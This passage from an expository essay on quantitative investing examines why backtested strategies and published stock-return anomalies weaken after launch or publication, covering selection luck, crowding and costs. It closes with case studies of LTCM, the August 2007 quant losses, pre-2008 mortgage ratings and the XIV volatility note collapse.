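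Sponsors had good reason to want an impressive backtest. During a fund's first year, a backtested return one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra 6 percentage points of new money a month, compared with a median of 11%. The word "mirage" is a little too strong, though. Huang and colleagues found that alpha fell from 2.81% to 0.86% in the half of the sample whose indexes had been less volatile before launch, but it was still significantly above zero.

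### When launch follows a boom

If a worthless strategy is selected by luck, its returns should later fall back to average, but some funds do much worse. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2022) compares broad funds, including smart-beta ones, with specialised funds that buy a single industry or a theme such as cannabis or working from home. It covers nearly every US stock ETF; the early version summarised in CXO Advisory's *Evolution of Broad-based and Specialized ETFs* covered 1,080 of them from 1993 to 2019.

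Broad funds earned about what their risks would predict. In their first five years, specialised funds earned about 6% a year less than their risks would predict, or roughly 30% in total. Fees don't explain the shortfall, because the underlying indexes did about as badly. Ben-David and colleagues also rejected the explanation that investors accepted low returns in exchange for protection against some other risk. Investors tended to withdraw their money after poor results, which would make little sense if they had bought the funds as insurance.

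They favour the explanation that sponsors launched the funds when the stocks were already too expensive. The stocks had recently risen sharply, received favourable press coverage and become expensive relative to book value. After launch, the coverage became less favourable and analysts repeatedly cut their growth forecasts. Nobody needed to search thousands of rules to find these themes. The past returns were real, and the mistake was to expect them to continue. Correcting for the number of trials would not have helped, because the rise in prices that produced the good record also led to the later losses.

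### Which causes the studies can separate

A strategy's live results can fall short of its backtest because of selection luck, changed market conditions, look-ahead bias, or costs and execution. The studies differ in what evidence they provide on these four reasons.

| Strategies | Who chose them | Live record | Result | Causes the design can help isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 888 Quantopian algorithms | Users of the website | At least 6 months, mostly without real money | Backtest explains about 2% of later variance | Selection luck, through the amount of backtesting |
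| 215 bank strategies | Investment banks | 4.6 years on average, index values | Median Sharpe ratio down 73% | Selection luck, indirectly through complexity |
| 370 indexes in Vanguard's study | Index providers | At least 6 months, index values | From 10.31% above the market to 0.93% below | None |
| Indexes of 238 smart-beta funds | Index providers and fund sponsors | 71 months on average, index values and real funds | Alpha from 2.77% to −0.44% | Selection luck, changed conditions, and costs |
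| Specialised funds | Fund sponsors | First 5 years, real money | About −6% a year after adjusting for risk | Changed conditions, through overpriced stocks at launch |

Costs are the easiest cause to measure, because an index has none and a fund that tracks it does. In the smart-beta study, alpha after launch was −0.44% for the indexes, −0.59% for the funds before fees and −0.87% after fees. Trading costs and fees therefore added 0.43 points to a fall of 3.22 points. Costs would account for a larger share of the fall in strategies that trade more often.

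Changed market conditions are harder to rule out. The smart-beta funds launched in different years, so a single bad year can't explain all the falls in performance. But 60% of them launched between 2015 and 2018 and the data end in 2019, so most of the live records cover much the same period. The 238 funds therefore provide far fewer than 238 independent tests. The bank and Quantopian records also overlap, so they have the same weakness.

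None of the studies can separate look-ahead bias from selection luck. Both inflate results only until the designer fixes the rule, so a sharp drop in performance at that date is equally good evidence for either. More backtesting or a more complex rule also creates more opportunities for look-ahead bias, as well as for selection luck. To tell the two apart, someone would have to read the code and check what information each simulated trade used, which Quantopian's own researchers were not allowed to do.

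## What happens to published return patterns after publication

Academic articles provide a better-dated record than commercial strategies do, because each article states which years of data it used and has a publication date. Since the 1970s, researchers have published hundreds of return patterns, such as low stock returns after firms issue many new shares. Anyone can compute the returns from trading on such a pattern in later years and see how much of the original result remains.

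### Three periods for each pattern

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 patterns from 80 peer-reviewed articles. For each pattern, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks that should do best according to the article and selling short the fifth that should do worst. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, and profits if the price falls. The pattern's return is the difference between the two groups' returns, before trading costs.

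They then split each pattern's record into three periods.

| Period | Average length | Mean return per month | Estimated fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 27 years | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 4.7 years | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication, to 2013 | 13 years | 0.26% | 58% |

The figures in the last column come from a regression that compares each pattern's return with its own earlier average. The simple averages would give falls of 31% and 55% instead.

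The returns after publication are live. Those between the end of the sample and publication are only partly live, because the typical article appeared online about 44 months after its sample ended, and the researchers could have looked at some of the newer prices before they finished.

### What the split says about luck

Selection luck should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, while most investors learn of a pattern only when the article comes out. Write b for the part of the original return that was luck, and a₁ and a₂ for the return that informed traders remove before and after publication. The two falls are then

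$$D_1 = b + a_1, \qquad D_2 = b + a_2.$$

McLean and Pontiff estimate that, compared with the original sample period, returns were 0.150 percentage points a month lower between the end of that period and publication, and 0.337 points lower after publication. If trading before publication did not raise returns, luck accounts for at most 0.150 points of the decline, or 26% of the original return. Traders must then have removed at least the other 0.187 points, or 32% of the original return, after publication.

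The 26% is itself a rough estimate. Its standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from zero to 52%.

The 26% limit on luck also depends on the assumption that early traders only lower a pattern's return. But money flowing into a strategy can raise its return for a while by pushing up the prices of the stocks it holds. In that case a₁ would be negative, and luck could exceed 26%. Luck could also exceed 26% if authors checked the years after their sample and quietly dropped the patterns that had stopped working.

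In the first 12 months after the original samples ended, returns were almost as high as in the samples, and they fell only later. McLean and Pontiff take this as a sign that researchers didn't choose flattering end dates, because returns would then have dropped immediately. But any returns due to luck should also have disappeared immediately, so the strong first year is hard to explain if luck played a large role. This evidence covers only one year per pattern, however, and McLean and Pontiff warn that splitting the data so finely leaves little statistical power.

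Finally, the split assumes that nothing else reduced the patterns' true returns over time. Because the articles came out in different years, McLean and Pontiff could compare each pattern with the others in the same month, which removes anything that affected all of them equally. With that adjustment, the fall after publication was still 53%.

### Signs that investors used the articles

If investors traded on these articles, trading volume and short selling should also have changed. Trading volume in the stocks concerned was 18.7% higher after publication, adjusted for the general rise in volume. Short selling also shifted towards the stocks that the articles predicted would do badly. During the original samples, the share of stock sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher for the predicted losers than for the predicted winners. That gap was 0.31 points between the end of the samples and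 publication, and 0.46 points after publication. The increase before publication suggests that some investors already knew of the patterns, in which case luck accounts for less than the full 26%.

After publication, a pattern's return also began to move with those of other published patterns. Before publication, it had tended to rise and fall with the returns of other unpublished patterns and had no link to those of published ones. Afterward, its link to unpublished patterns almost vanished, and a 1% return on the published patterns went with about 0.64% on the newly published one. Crowding, with the same investors buying and selling all the published patterns at once, should produce this change, but luck in the original sample would not.

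Returns after publication were also higher for patterns that relied on small, illiquid or erratic stocks, which are costly or risky to trade.

Returns fell further for patterns with higher original returns, by an extra 0.21 percentage points a month for each standard deviation of original return. This finding is less informative about the cause of the decline, because traders would naturally pursue the most profitable patterns, and the highest original returns should also contain the most luck.

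### How many of the patterns are real

Researchers disagree about whether most of these patterns exist. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 and concluded that most fail to replicate. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, concluded that most do replicate. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, estimate that publication bias accounts for only 10–15% of the original returns. Publication bias is selection luck across a whole literature, because journals prefer striking results and lucky results are more often striking.

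| Study | Patterns | Weight given to each stock | Test | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 452, US | By market value, so small stocks count for little | Each pattern alone, t-statistic of at least 1.96, or 2.78 to allow for multiple testing | 35% pass at 1.96, 18% at 2.78 |
| Jensen and colleagues | 153, in 93 countries | By market value, with a cap on the largest firms | All patterns together, in one Bayesian model | 82% replicate |
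| Chen and Zimmermann | 207, US | As in the original articles | Reproduction of the original result, then a model of the luck in it | 88% have a t-statistic above 2 |

Part of the disagreement is about very small firms, known as microcaps. The blog post *Pockets of Replicability* quotes Hou and colleagues' figures, which put microcaps at 60.7% of all stocks but only 3.2% of the market's value. A portfolio that puts the same amount into every stock would therefore have about 61 cents of each dollar in microcaps, while one weighted by market value would have about 3 cents. Many original articles used equal weights. They also often set the cut-offs for "high" and "low" using all listed firms, which fills the extreme groups with tiny ones. Hou and colleagues used market-value weights and took their cut-offs from the New York Stock Exchange, where firms are larger.

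Over the original articles' sample periods, that method gives a failure rate of 65%. Giving microcaps their full influence lowers the rate to 43%, so the choice of weights accounts for about 22 percentage points. The right weights depend on the purpose. A large fund can't put 61% of its money into firms that make up 3% of the market, but a researcher testing whether prices are predictable has no reason to ignore those firms.

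The remaining failures depend more on which patterns each team counted. Chen and Zimmermann report that the original articles had shown clear statistical significance for only about 26% of the long-short strategies that Hou and colleagues tested. A strategy that was never significant can't fail to replicate in the ordinary sense. Chen and Zimmermann also say that small stocks do not explain the failures at all, which is hard to reconcile with the 22 points.

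The pass rate also depends on which patterns are tested. According to CXO Advisory, 106 of the 452 patterns concern trading frictions, such as how easily a stock trades, and Hou and colleagues found that 96% of this group failed. Excluding them would raise the pass rate from 35% to about 45%.

A failed test is also weak evidence that a pattern is false. Suppose all 452 patterns were real but faint, each with an expected t-statistic of 1.6. About 36% would pass by reaching 1.96. Now suppose 32% were so strong that they always passed, and the rest were false. If 5% of the false ones passed by luck, the overall pass rate would be about 35%. Nearly the same pass rate is therefore compatible with every pattern being real and with two-thirds of them being false.

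### Learning from the other patterns

Jensen and colleagues deal with faint patterns by estimating all the patterns together. They sort the patterns into 13 themes and argue that the large number of patterns strengthens the evidence for each pattern. A small example shows how this can work, though it may seem to contradict the usual concern about multiple testing.

Suppose the true returns in a family of similar patterns average 0.3% a month, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. One member has an estimated return of 0.3% with a standard error of 0.2%, so its t-statistic is 1.5, which is not statistically significant on its own. Taking the rest of the family into account leaves the estimate at 0.3% but cuts the uncertainty to 0.09%, which puts the estimate more than three standard errors above zero.

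This is only as good as the estimate for the family. If researchers published every member because it had done well on the same US data, the family's average is too high as well. The best evidence against this is that the patterns also worked in a large new data set covering 93 countries, most of which played no part in the original selection. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* contrasts the 82% with the 35% in more pessimistic work. The 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the patterns make money, because the returns exclude trading costs, as LeCompte notes in *Re-examining Equity Factor Research Replicability*.

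### Estimating publication bias from the t-statistics

Chen and Zimmermann use the size of the published t-statistics to estimate how much of them is due to luck. If all the patterns were worthless, a t-statistic beyond 4 would turn up about once in 16,000 trials. Yet 74 of their 207 patterns have t-statistics beyond 4, and finding that many by luck would have required more than a million trials. Most of these patterns date from before anyone searched on that scale.

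Their simplest model writes each t-statistic as t = θ + Z, where θ is the pattern's true return in standard errors and Z is normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1. They assume that θ averages zero across researchers' ideas and that journals publish only results with t above 2. The published t-statistics fit this model best when θ has a standard deviation of about 3. The expected true value of a published pattern is then

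$$E[\theta \mid t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + 3^2}\right)t = 0.9\,t,$$

so only a tenth of the published result is luck. This is the same shrinkage as in the earlier example of 100 trading strategies, where the winner kept only 31% of its score. The difference is that those strategies had true Sharpe ratios that varied less than the estimation error, while the true returns here vary three times as much as the error.

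More elaborate models by three teams give corrections of 10–15%, and a chance of about 6% or less that a published pattern has no positive return. One is by Harvey, Liu and Zhu, who are better known for proposing a t-statistic threshold of 3. Chen and Zimmermann interpret that model as implying that 81% of the patterns with t-statistics between 1.96 and 3 are real.

The weak point is the assumption about Z. If researchers tried ten versions of a pattern and reported the best, the model underestimates how much of the reported return was luck. Chen and Zimmermann's successful reproductions don't settle this, because repeating the chosen version on the same data also reproduces the luck. Later returns are a better check. In Chen and Zimmermann's data, patterns kept 74% of their original return in the first three years after the sample ended. That is consistent with luck making up 10–15% of the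 original return, but also with a larger share.

They also limit the conclusion to patterns that rank stocks against one another. For rules that forecast the return of the whole market, two reviews found that results often could not be reproduced and that publication bias appears to have a much larger effect. This makes sense because a ranking rule involves bets on thousands of stocks each month, while a market forecast involves only one bet.

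### Patterns that nobody had to explain

Researchers usually offer an explanation for the pattern they publish, and many investors believe a good explanation protects against overfitting. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tested this by comparing published patterns with ones a computer found without any theory.

They started with 241 items from company accounts and added the firm's market value. They divided each of the 242 items, and the yearly change in each, by each of 65 suitable denominators. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios. Every June, they ranked stocks by each ratio, using accounts at least six months old, and simulated buying the stocks in one extreme tenth and short selling those in the other.

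For each of 199 published patterns, they then selected all the ratios that had a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 over that pattern's original sample. About 6,000 ratios qualified each time. They scaled every pattern to earn 1% a month in the original sample and followed the returns afterwards, for a median of about 20 years. The published patterns kept 53% of their original return, and the mined ratios kept 51%.

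Mining worked this well because so many of the ratios were informative. If none of them had predicted anything, only about 1,300 of the 29,315 should have reached a t-statistic of 2 by luck. But 6,000 did, so luck can account for less than a quarter of them. For comparison, Chen and colleagues built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in stocks' ticker symbols, for example by buying firms whose symbol starts with A and selling short those whose symbol starts with B. The portfolios that passed the same test earned roughly nothing afterwards.

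The ticker search was also about a tenth the size of the accounting search. So the number of trials was a poor guide to how well the winners would do, and the share of good candidates mattered far more.

The computer search also turned up the same ideas as the researchers. Chen and colleagues found that the 20 items that best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980 all belong to themes that later became well known, such as heavy investment, new share issues and growing inventories. Researchers had published only a handful of patterns at the time, and they took decades to publish some of these themes.

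### Whether an explanation helps

Whether a pattern's return lasts after publication should depend partly on its cause. If the return is a reward for taking risk, it should last even when everyone knows about it, because investors who dislike the risk will still stay away. If it comes from other investors' mistakes, it should shrink as traders learn about the pattern and trade against those mistakes.

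Chen and colleagues read each original article and sorted the patterns by the explanation it gave, which was risk for 36, mispricing for 117 and unclear for 46. The patterns attributed to risk did worst, losing about 71% of their return after the original sample, compared with 42% for the rest. The extra loss has a standard error of 15 points, so it is only marginally significant, but the decline in the risk-based patterns is itself clearly significant.

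Among patterns that came with a mathematical model, those with more rigorous models did worse, although only 25 patterns had a model and only six of those had the most rigorous kind.

This is strong evidence that an explanation in a published article adds little once the historical return is known, but not that prior knowledge is useless. The choice to mine company accounts rather than ticker symbols relied on prior knowledge, since accountants designed those accounts to provide information about a firm's prospects. That choice may account for most of the protection against overfitting in this comparison.

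The study also doesn't separate predictions that authors wrote down before looking at the data from explanations they found afterward, so it isn't a test of theories that came first. An author who has already seen a high return can usually find a reason for it, and that reason is little evidence of whether the return will last. A prediction made beforehand would be better evidence.

The overlap between mined and published patterns is another difficulty. If a mined ratio is close to a published one, the mined group partly repeats what the researchers found, and similar later returns are less surprising. Chen and colleagues did find that the mined patterns are quite distinct from one another, with more than 80% of the correlations between them below 0.25 in size. Their conclusion also covers only articles published between 1973 and 2016, before machine learning became common in the field.

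An investor could not have earned the mined returns in full, either. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues ranked all the ratios every June by their average return over the previous 30 years. When they weighted stocks equally, the fifth of ratios with the most negative returns, which an investor could have traded in reverse, kept 83% of their average return in the following year. When they weighted stocks by market value, that fifth kept only 43%. Some of that gap is probably due to luck, because the value-weighted returns had an average t-statistic of about 2 to begin with, compared with 4 for the equal-weighted returns.

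### Luck, crowding or a changed market

McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall after publication to investors who read the articles. But trading also became cheaper and faster over the same years, and hedge funds grew, so the patterns might have weakened even if no one had published them. The average publication year in their sample is 2000, so much of the record after publication comes from this period. McLean and Pontiff tested for a general decline and for a break in 1993, and the effect of publication remained.

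When Chen and colleagues allowed for lower returns after 2004, they no longer found a fall at the end of the original sample for patterns not attributed to risk. They estimated a rise of 0.7% of the original return, with a standard error of 14.5 points, while returns after 2004 were lower by about 60% of the original level. If luck were the main cause of the decline, returns should have fallen when each sample ended, whatever the year. The standard error still allows for a fall of up to about 28% due to luck, so the result is consistent with McLean and Pontiff's bound. It is harder to reconcile with their view that publication itself drove the decline.

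A computer search selected 20 strategies for their results from 1963 to 1980. Their average return did not decline between 1981 and 2004, but it then fell to about 40% of its original level. Luck in the selection can't explain a decline that began 24 years later. Lower trading costs could explain it, and so could the articles published on the same themes by then.

Quantpedia's *In-Sample vs. Out-Of-Sample Analysis of Trading Strategies* (2023) summarises a study by Jacobs and Müller of 231 patterns in 39 countries, which found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Either of two causes would produce this result. Professional traders may have been most active in the United States, or selection luck may have inflated the US returns, because researchers found most of these patterns in US data.

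Crowding cannot explain weak returns in data from before the original samples, since nobody could trade on an article decades before it appeared. Linnainmaa and Roberts (2018) found weaker returns in those earlier years too, and concluded that most patterns based on company accounts are probably the product of data snooping. Chen and Zimmermann instead attribute most of the decline far from the original samples to real changes in returns, arguing that a decline caused by luck should already show up in the first years after a sample ends. Their argument is persuasive for later data. For the earlier years, it requires that markets were different enough for a real pattern to be missing, which is possible but harder to check.

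Quantpedia, which sells access to a database of strategies, also compared the results of 355 strategies in shares, bonds, commodities and cryptocurrencies before and after the end of the data used in the source articles. The median Sharpe ratio fell 44%, from 1.18 to 0.66, compared with a 73% fall for investment banks' products. The 44% figure may understate the decline, because the comparison includes only strategies that the company had kept up to date, and it may have been more likely to maintain the successful ones.

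Patterns published more recently seem to fare worse. Quantpedia reports that Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) found that the loss of Sharpe ratio after publication grows by around 5% with each later year of publication. Traders may now copy published patterns faster, but researchers have also searched the same price records for longer, so each new pattern is selected from a larger number of candidates.

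## Crises in which models fitted to history failed

Most published return patterns faded over years, but some strategies with good records lost much of their investors' money within days or weeks. The losses in four well-known crises between 1998 and 2018 came largely from events missing from past data, crowding, heavy borrowing, and trades so large that they changed the prices the strategy depended on. Choosing strategies that had succeeded by luck explains little of these losses, although people often blame overfitting.

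### Losses missing from the record

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, describe a gamble with a 98% chance of paying $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million. On average it pays $78,000. Someone who watches ten rounds has an 82% chance of seeing no loss. In that case, her record shows ten identical gains, so its volatility is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite. The deflated Sharpe ratio can't allow for a loss that is missing from the sample.

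If a disaster has a probability p each year, independently of other years, then n years pass without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest annual probability that a clean record can't rule out at the usual level of confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If each year's risk is the same and independent, ten years without a crisis only rule out a yearly crisis probability above 26% at 95% confidence, and fifty years only rule out one above 6%. The problem is worst for investors who borrow, because a calm record makes borrowing look safe. Khandani and Lo point out that some funds' own trading dampened price swings, and that low volatility estimates were then used to justify more debt.

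### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), founded in 1994, was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. Many of its trades were bets that the gap between two related prices would close. For example, it might buy a bond and sell short a similar but more expensive one. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which conducted the official US inquiry, concluded in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the fund was generally betting that the extra returns on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink from historically high levels. Conventional risk models of the time were based on data from calmer years, and the fund expected its trades in different markets to have low correlations.

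That expectation made a large difference to the estimated risk. If N equally risky trades all have correlation ρ with one another, an equal mix of them has

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho}$$

times the standard deviation of a single trade. With 100 independent trades, this is 10%. If the correlation rises to 0.3, it is 55%, so the portfolio is more than five times as risky although no single trade has changed.

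LTCM earned its returns with real money, making about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and nearly 20% in 1997. Outsiders had checked little beyond these returns. The fund's balance sheets showed lenders few details of its risks, and each lender knew only about its own dealings with the fund. LTCM maintained that its portfolio was about as risky as an investment in the S&P 500 without borrowing. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets suggests that lenders may have accepted this, or had models that gave similar results. In its report *Long-Term Capital Management*, the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, also found weak credit controls at banks and brokers.

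At the end of 1997, the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its positions as large as before. That left it with $4.8 billion of capital and about $125 billion of assets, a ratio of 26 to 1. On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, so the gaps widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone. Its capital fell from $4.1 billion at the end of July to $2.3 billion a month later. On 23 September, 14 of the firms it dealt with agreed to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

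The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, which was 44% of its capital but only about 1.4% of its assets. The loss raised its ratio of assets to capital to about 54 to 1. To return to 26 to 1 without new money, the fund would have had to sell about $65 billion of assets when few people wanted to buy them. In some futures markets it held well over 10% of all open contracts, so its own sales would have pushed prices further against it. The inquiry found that the fund's models had underestimated this effect.

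The evidence therefore suggests that the fund collapsed because it had borrowed heavily, its trades became more correlated in the crisis, and its positions were too large to sell. Selection luck can't be ruled out, because three good years are a short record and the inquiry didn't examine how the fund had chosen its trades. But the firms that took over the fund got their money back and wound it down by early 2000, which suggests that many of the trades were sound for an owner who could wait. A correction for multiple testing might have lowered the expected profit from each trade, but it would not have revealed that the trades could all lose money together or that the fund could not survive such a loss.

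### Quantitative share funds, August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. They bought some shares and sold others short in similar amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. The funds kept their methods secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that two academic papers had proposed in 1990.

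Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With N shares, the holding in share i is

$$w_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right),$$

where $R_{i,t-1}$ is that share's return on the previous day and $R_{m,t-1}$ is the average return of all the shares. It makes money if yesterday's moves partly reverse. Because sellers have often pushed the losers down, the strategy also gets paid for buying when others want to sell.

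Khandani and Lo ran the rule on several thousand US shares from 1995 to August 2007. The rule dates from 1990, so all of these returns are out of sample, but the simulation involved no real money and left out trading costs. The annual Sharpe ratio was at least 3.46 in every full year from 1995 to 2006. The best of a million worthless strategies tested on twelve years of data would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.4 on average. Costs would have greatly reduced the rule's ratio, especially in the early years, but selection luck plainly did not produce the pattern.

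The strategy's average return also fell over the record, from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, while more money flowed into similar funds. By the start of 2007, share funds of this broad type in one hedge-fund database managed over $160 billion. To match the 1998 return in 2006, an investor would have needed about $8 of long and short positions for each dollar of capital, compared with $2 in 1998. Khandani and Lo therefore calculated the returns at both levels of leverage.

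| Date in August 2007 | Return with $2 of positions per dollar | Return with $8 of positions per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | 0.50% | 2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | 5.92% | 23.67% |

Investors who kept the larger positions all week would have lost 5.5%. Halving those positions on Thursday evening would have increased the loss to about 15%, and selling everything would have increased it to about 24%. Many real funds reduced their positions before Friday, some because lenders required it. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds.

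Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns were normally distributed with constant volatility, even one such day would be too improbable to expect in the history of the universe. Khandani and Lo reasonably conclude that this description of returns was wrong. Either extreme days were much more common than a normal distribution implies, or volatility sometimes jumped.

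They think at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had shorted. The similar funds then cut their own positions, which added to the losses. The rebound on Friday fits this explanation, because prices should recover once forced selling ends. The US stock market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall can't explain the first losses.

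Crowding was partly a result of backtesting. Managers used similar methods on the same historical data, so they found the same patterns and bought the same shares. Crowding can also cause losses in a strategy that doesn't predict returns. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one fund quickly closes its positions, all the others lose money. The losses of August 2007 are therefore weak evidence about whether the funds' original patterns were real.

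The evidence for this account is indirect, since Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, and they call their explanation tentative. In *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), they later used transaction data and portfolios based on five common ways of choosing shares. They found that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year, with a brief burst of forced selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. A simulated strategy that traded within the day lost money that week but made money before and after, which suggests that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn.

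### The same strategy in 1998

The LTCM crisis had barely hurt the simple strategy from the August 2007 study. In August and September 1998, the strategy averaged about 0.8% a day before costs, compared with 0.57% over the whole year. It lost money on only six of 42 trading days. Its worst loss was 1.62% on 31 August, and it gained 6.59% the next day.

An investor could not have earned anything like these returns. The strategy traded around 5,000 shares every day, and most of its profit in 1998 came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. But this objection applies to good and bad days alike, and there was no sign of the forced selling seen in 2007.

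Khandani and Lo suggest that in 1998 fewer funds traded both bonds and shares, so losses in one market were less likely to force sales in the other. Investors also had less money in strategies of this kind, and the funds probably borrowed less. The rule was identical in both crises, so testing the rule alone could not have distinguished one crisis from the other. An investor would have needed to know who else was using the rule and how much they had borrowed.

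### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks combined thousands of home loans into pools and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The junior tranches absorbed the first losses, so the senior tranches would lose money only if many borrowers defaulted. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) repeated the process with tranches from many pools. Rating agencies rated most of the senior tranches triple-A, their highest rating.

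The agencies estimated default risk from decades of data in which house prices had fallen in some regions but not across the whole country. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's model for prime mortgages simulated 1,250 economic scenarios in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average, and that it gave little weight to a sharp national fall. The agencies also had few past defaults on mortgage securities from which to estimate correlations for CDOs.

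A small example shows how much the correlation matters. A pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and every default destroys half the loan's value. Junior tranches absorb the first 10% of losses, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is

$$\sum_{k=21}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{100-k},$$

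or about one in 50 million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a national housing slump, in which each borrower has a 20% chance of defaulting. Otherwise, the chance is 3.33%. Each borrower's overall default risk is still 5% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.33%), but defaults now tend to happen together, with a correlation of about 0.05 between any two. In a slump, there is a 44% chance that more than 20 borrowers default, so the senior tranche has a 4.4% chance of a loss overall.

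A CDO makes the mistake worse. Suppose it contains 100 middle tranches, each from a different pool, and each tranche loses money if more than ten borrowers in its pool default. The CDO's senior tranche loses money if more than 20 of these middle tranches do.

| Investment | Chance of a loss if all defaults are independent | Chance of a loss with a possible national slump |
|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche of one pool | 1 in 50 million | 4.4% |
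| Middle tranche of one pool | 1.1% | 10% |
| Senior tranche of the CDO | Practically zero | 10% |

In a slump, nearly all the middle tranches lose money at once, so owning 100 of them provides almost no protection. The CDO's senior tranche is then as likely to lose money as each of the tranches inside it.

An analyst whose data included no slump would observe a default rate of 3.3% and no correlation between defaults. If slumps occur independently in each five-year period, a 25-year record has a 59% chance of containing none. More loans from the same 25 years would make the analyst more confident in the wrong figures without reducing the real uncertainty, which comes from having only five periods.

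The agencies' checks were also poorly suited to the loans they rated. According to the commission, Moody's didn't introduce a model specifically for subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, until late 2006. By then it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. Lenders had relaxed their standards during the boom, so past borrowers would have been a poor guide to new ones even if house prices had not fallen.

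US house prices fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. It also downgraded more than 80% of its triple-A CDO bonds to junk (speculative grade).

The main statistical causes were an event missing from the data and the correlation it produced. The ratings also helped change the market they described by attracting investors, whose money financed more loans and supported house prices, and rising prices kept defaults low for a while. Selection played a part too, because a bank could consult several agencies and use the most favourable rating. If three agencies make equally noisy, independent and unbiased estimates of a tranche's risk, the lowest estimate is on average 0.85 standard errors too low. Correcting for this bias would help with disagreement between agencies, but not with a national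 slump that all of them had considered very unlikely.

### The XIV volatility note, February 2018

XIV was a note that the bank Credit Suisse sold to investors who wanted to bet on a calm stock market. Its value depended on futures contracts on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US shares to move over the next month. Each day the note moved by the same percentage as the futures but in the opposite direction, so it lost 10% if they rose by 10%.

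The note traded with real money from 2010, and its value mostly rose. The US appeals court opinion in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (Second Circuit, 2021) describes sharp falls in 2011, 2015 and 2016. Its account comes from the investors who sued the bank, because the court had to accept their factual claims as true at that stage. They say that in each fall, the bank bought futures to protect itself, which pushed futures prices higher than the market turmoil alone would have.

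The bank's prospectus for the note said, "The long term expected value of your ETNs [exchange-traded notes] is zero". Many investors nevertheless held such products as a long-term bet on low volatility, according to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks.

The danger came from the need to adjust the futures positions every day. To provide the opposite of the futures' return, an issuer with $100 of notes sells $100 of futures. If the futures rise by 20%, the notes fall to $80 but the futures position grows to $120, so the issuer must buy back $40 of futures to make the two equal again. A product that promises twice the futures' return must also buy $40 of futures for every $100 of assets it started with. The same rise increases its assets to $140 and its futures position from $200 to $240, but the position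 must be $280 to remain twice the assets.

In general, if products of both types have total assets A and futures rise by a fraction x, their issuers must buy futures worth 2Ax. Those purchases raise the price again. Write $x_0$ for the rise that would have happened without them, and k for the fractional rise that each dollar of purchases causes. Then

$$x = x_0 + 2kAx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{x_0}{1 - 2kA}.$$

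This assumes that each dollar has the same effect on the price, which is unlikely in a panic, but it shows why the products' size matters. If 2kA is 0.2, a 20% rise becomes 25%. If the products grow to four times that size, 2kA is 0.8 and the same rise becomes 100%, which makes the notes worthless. A backtest that treats the notes as too small to affect prices would estimate a 20% loss in both cases.

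On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, and XIV lost about a third of its value by the close of regular trading. The issuers then had to buy futures. Other traders knew this and had begun to bid up the price around half an hour earlier. According to the investors' account, Credit Suisse bought over 105,000 contracts in the next 15 minutes, about a quarter of the market. The note's calculated value dropped to just over $4, more than 96% below the previous day's. The bank could end the note after a fall of 80%, and it did, paying $5.99 for each one. Investors lost about $1.8 billion.

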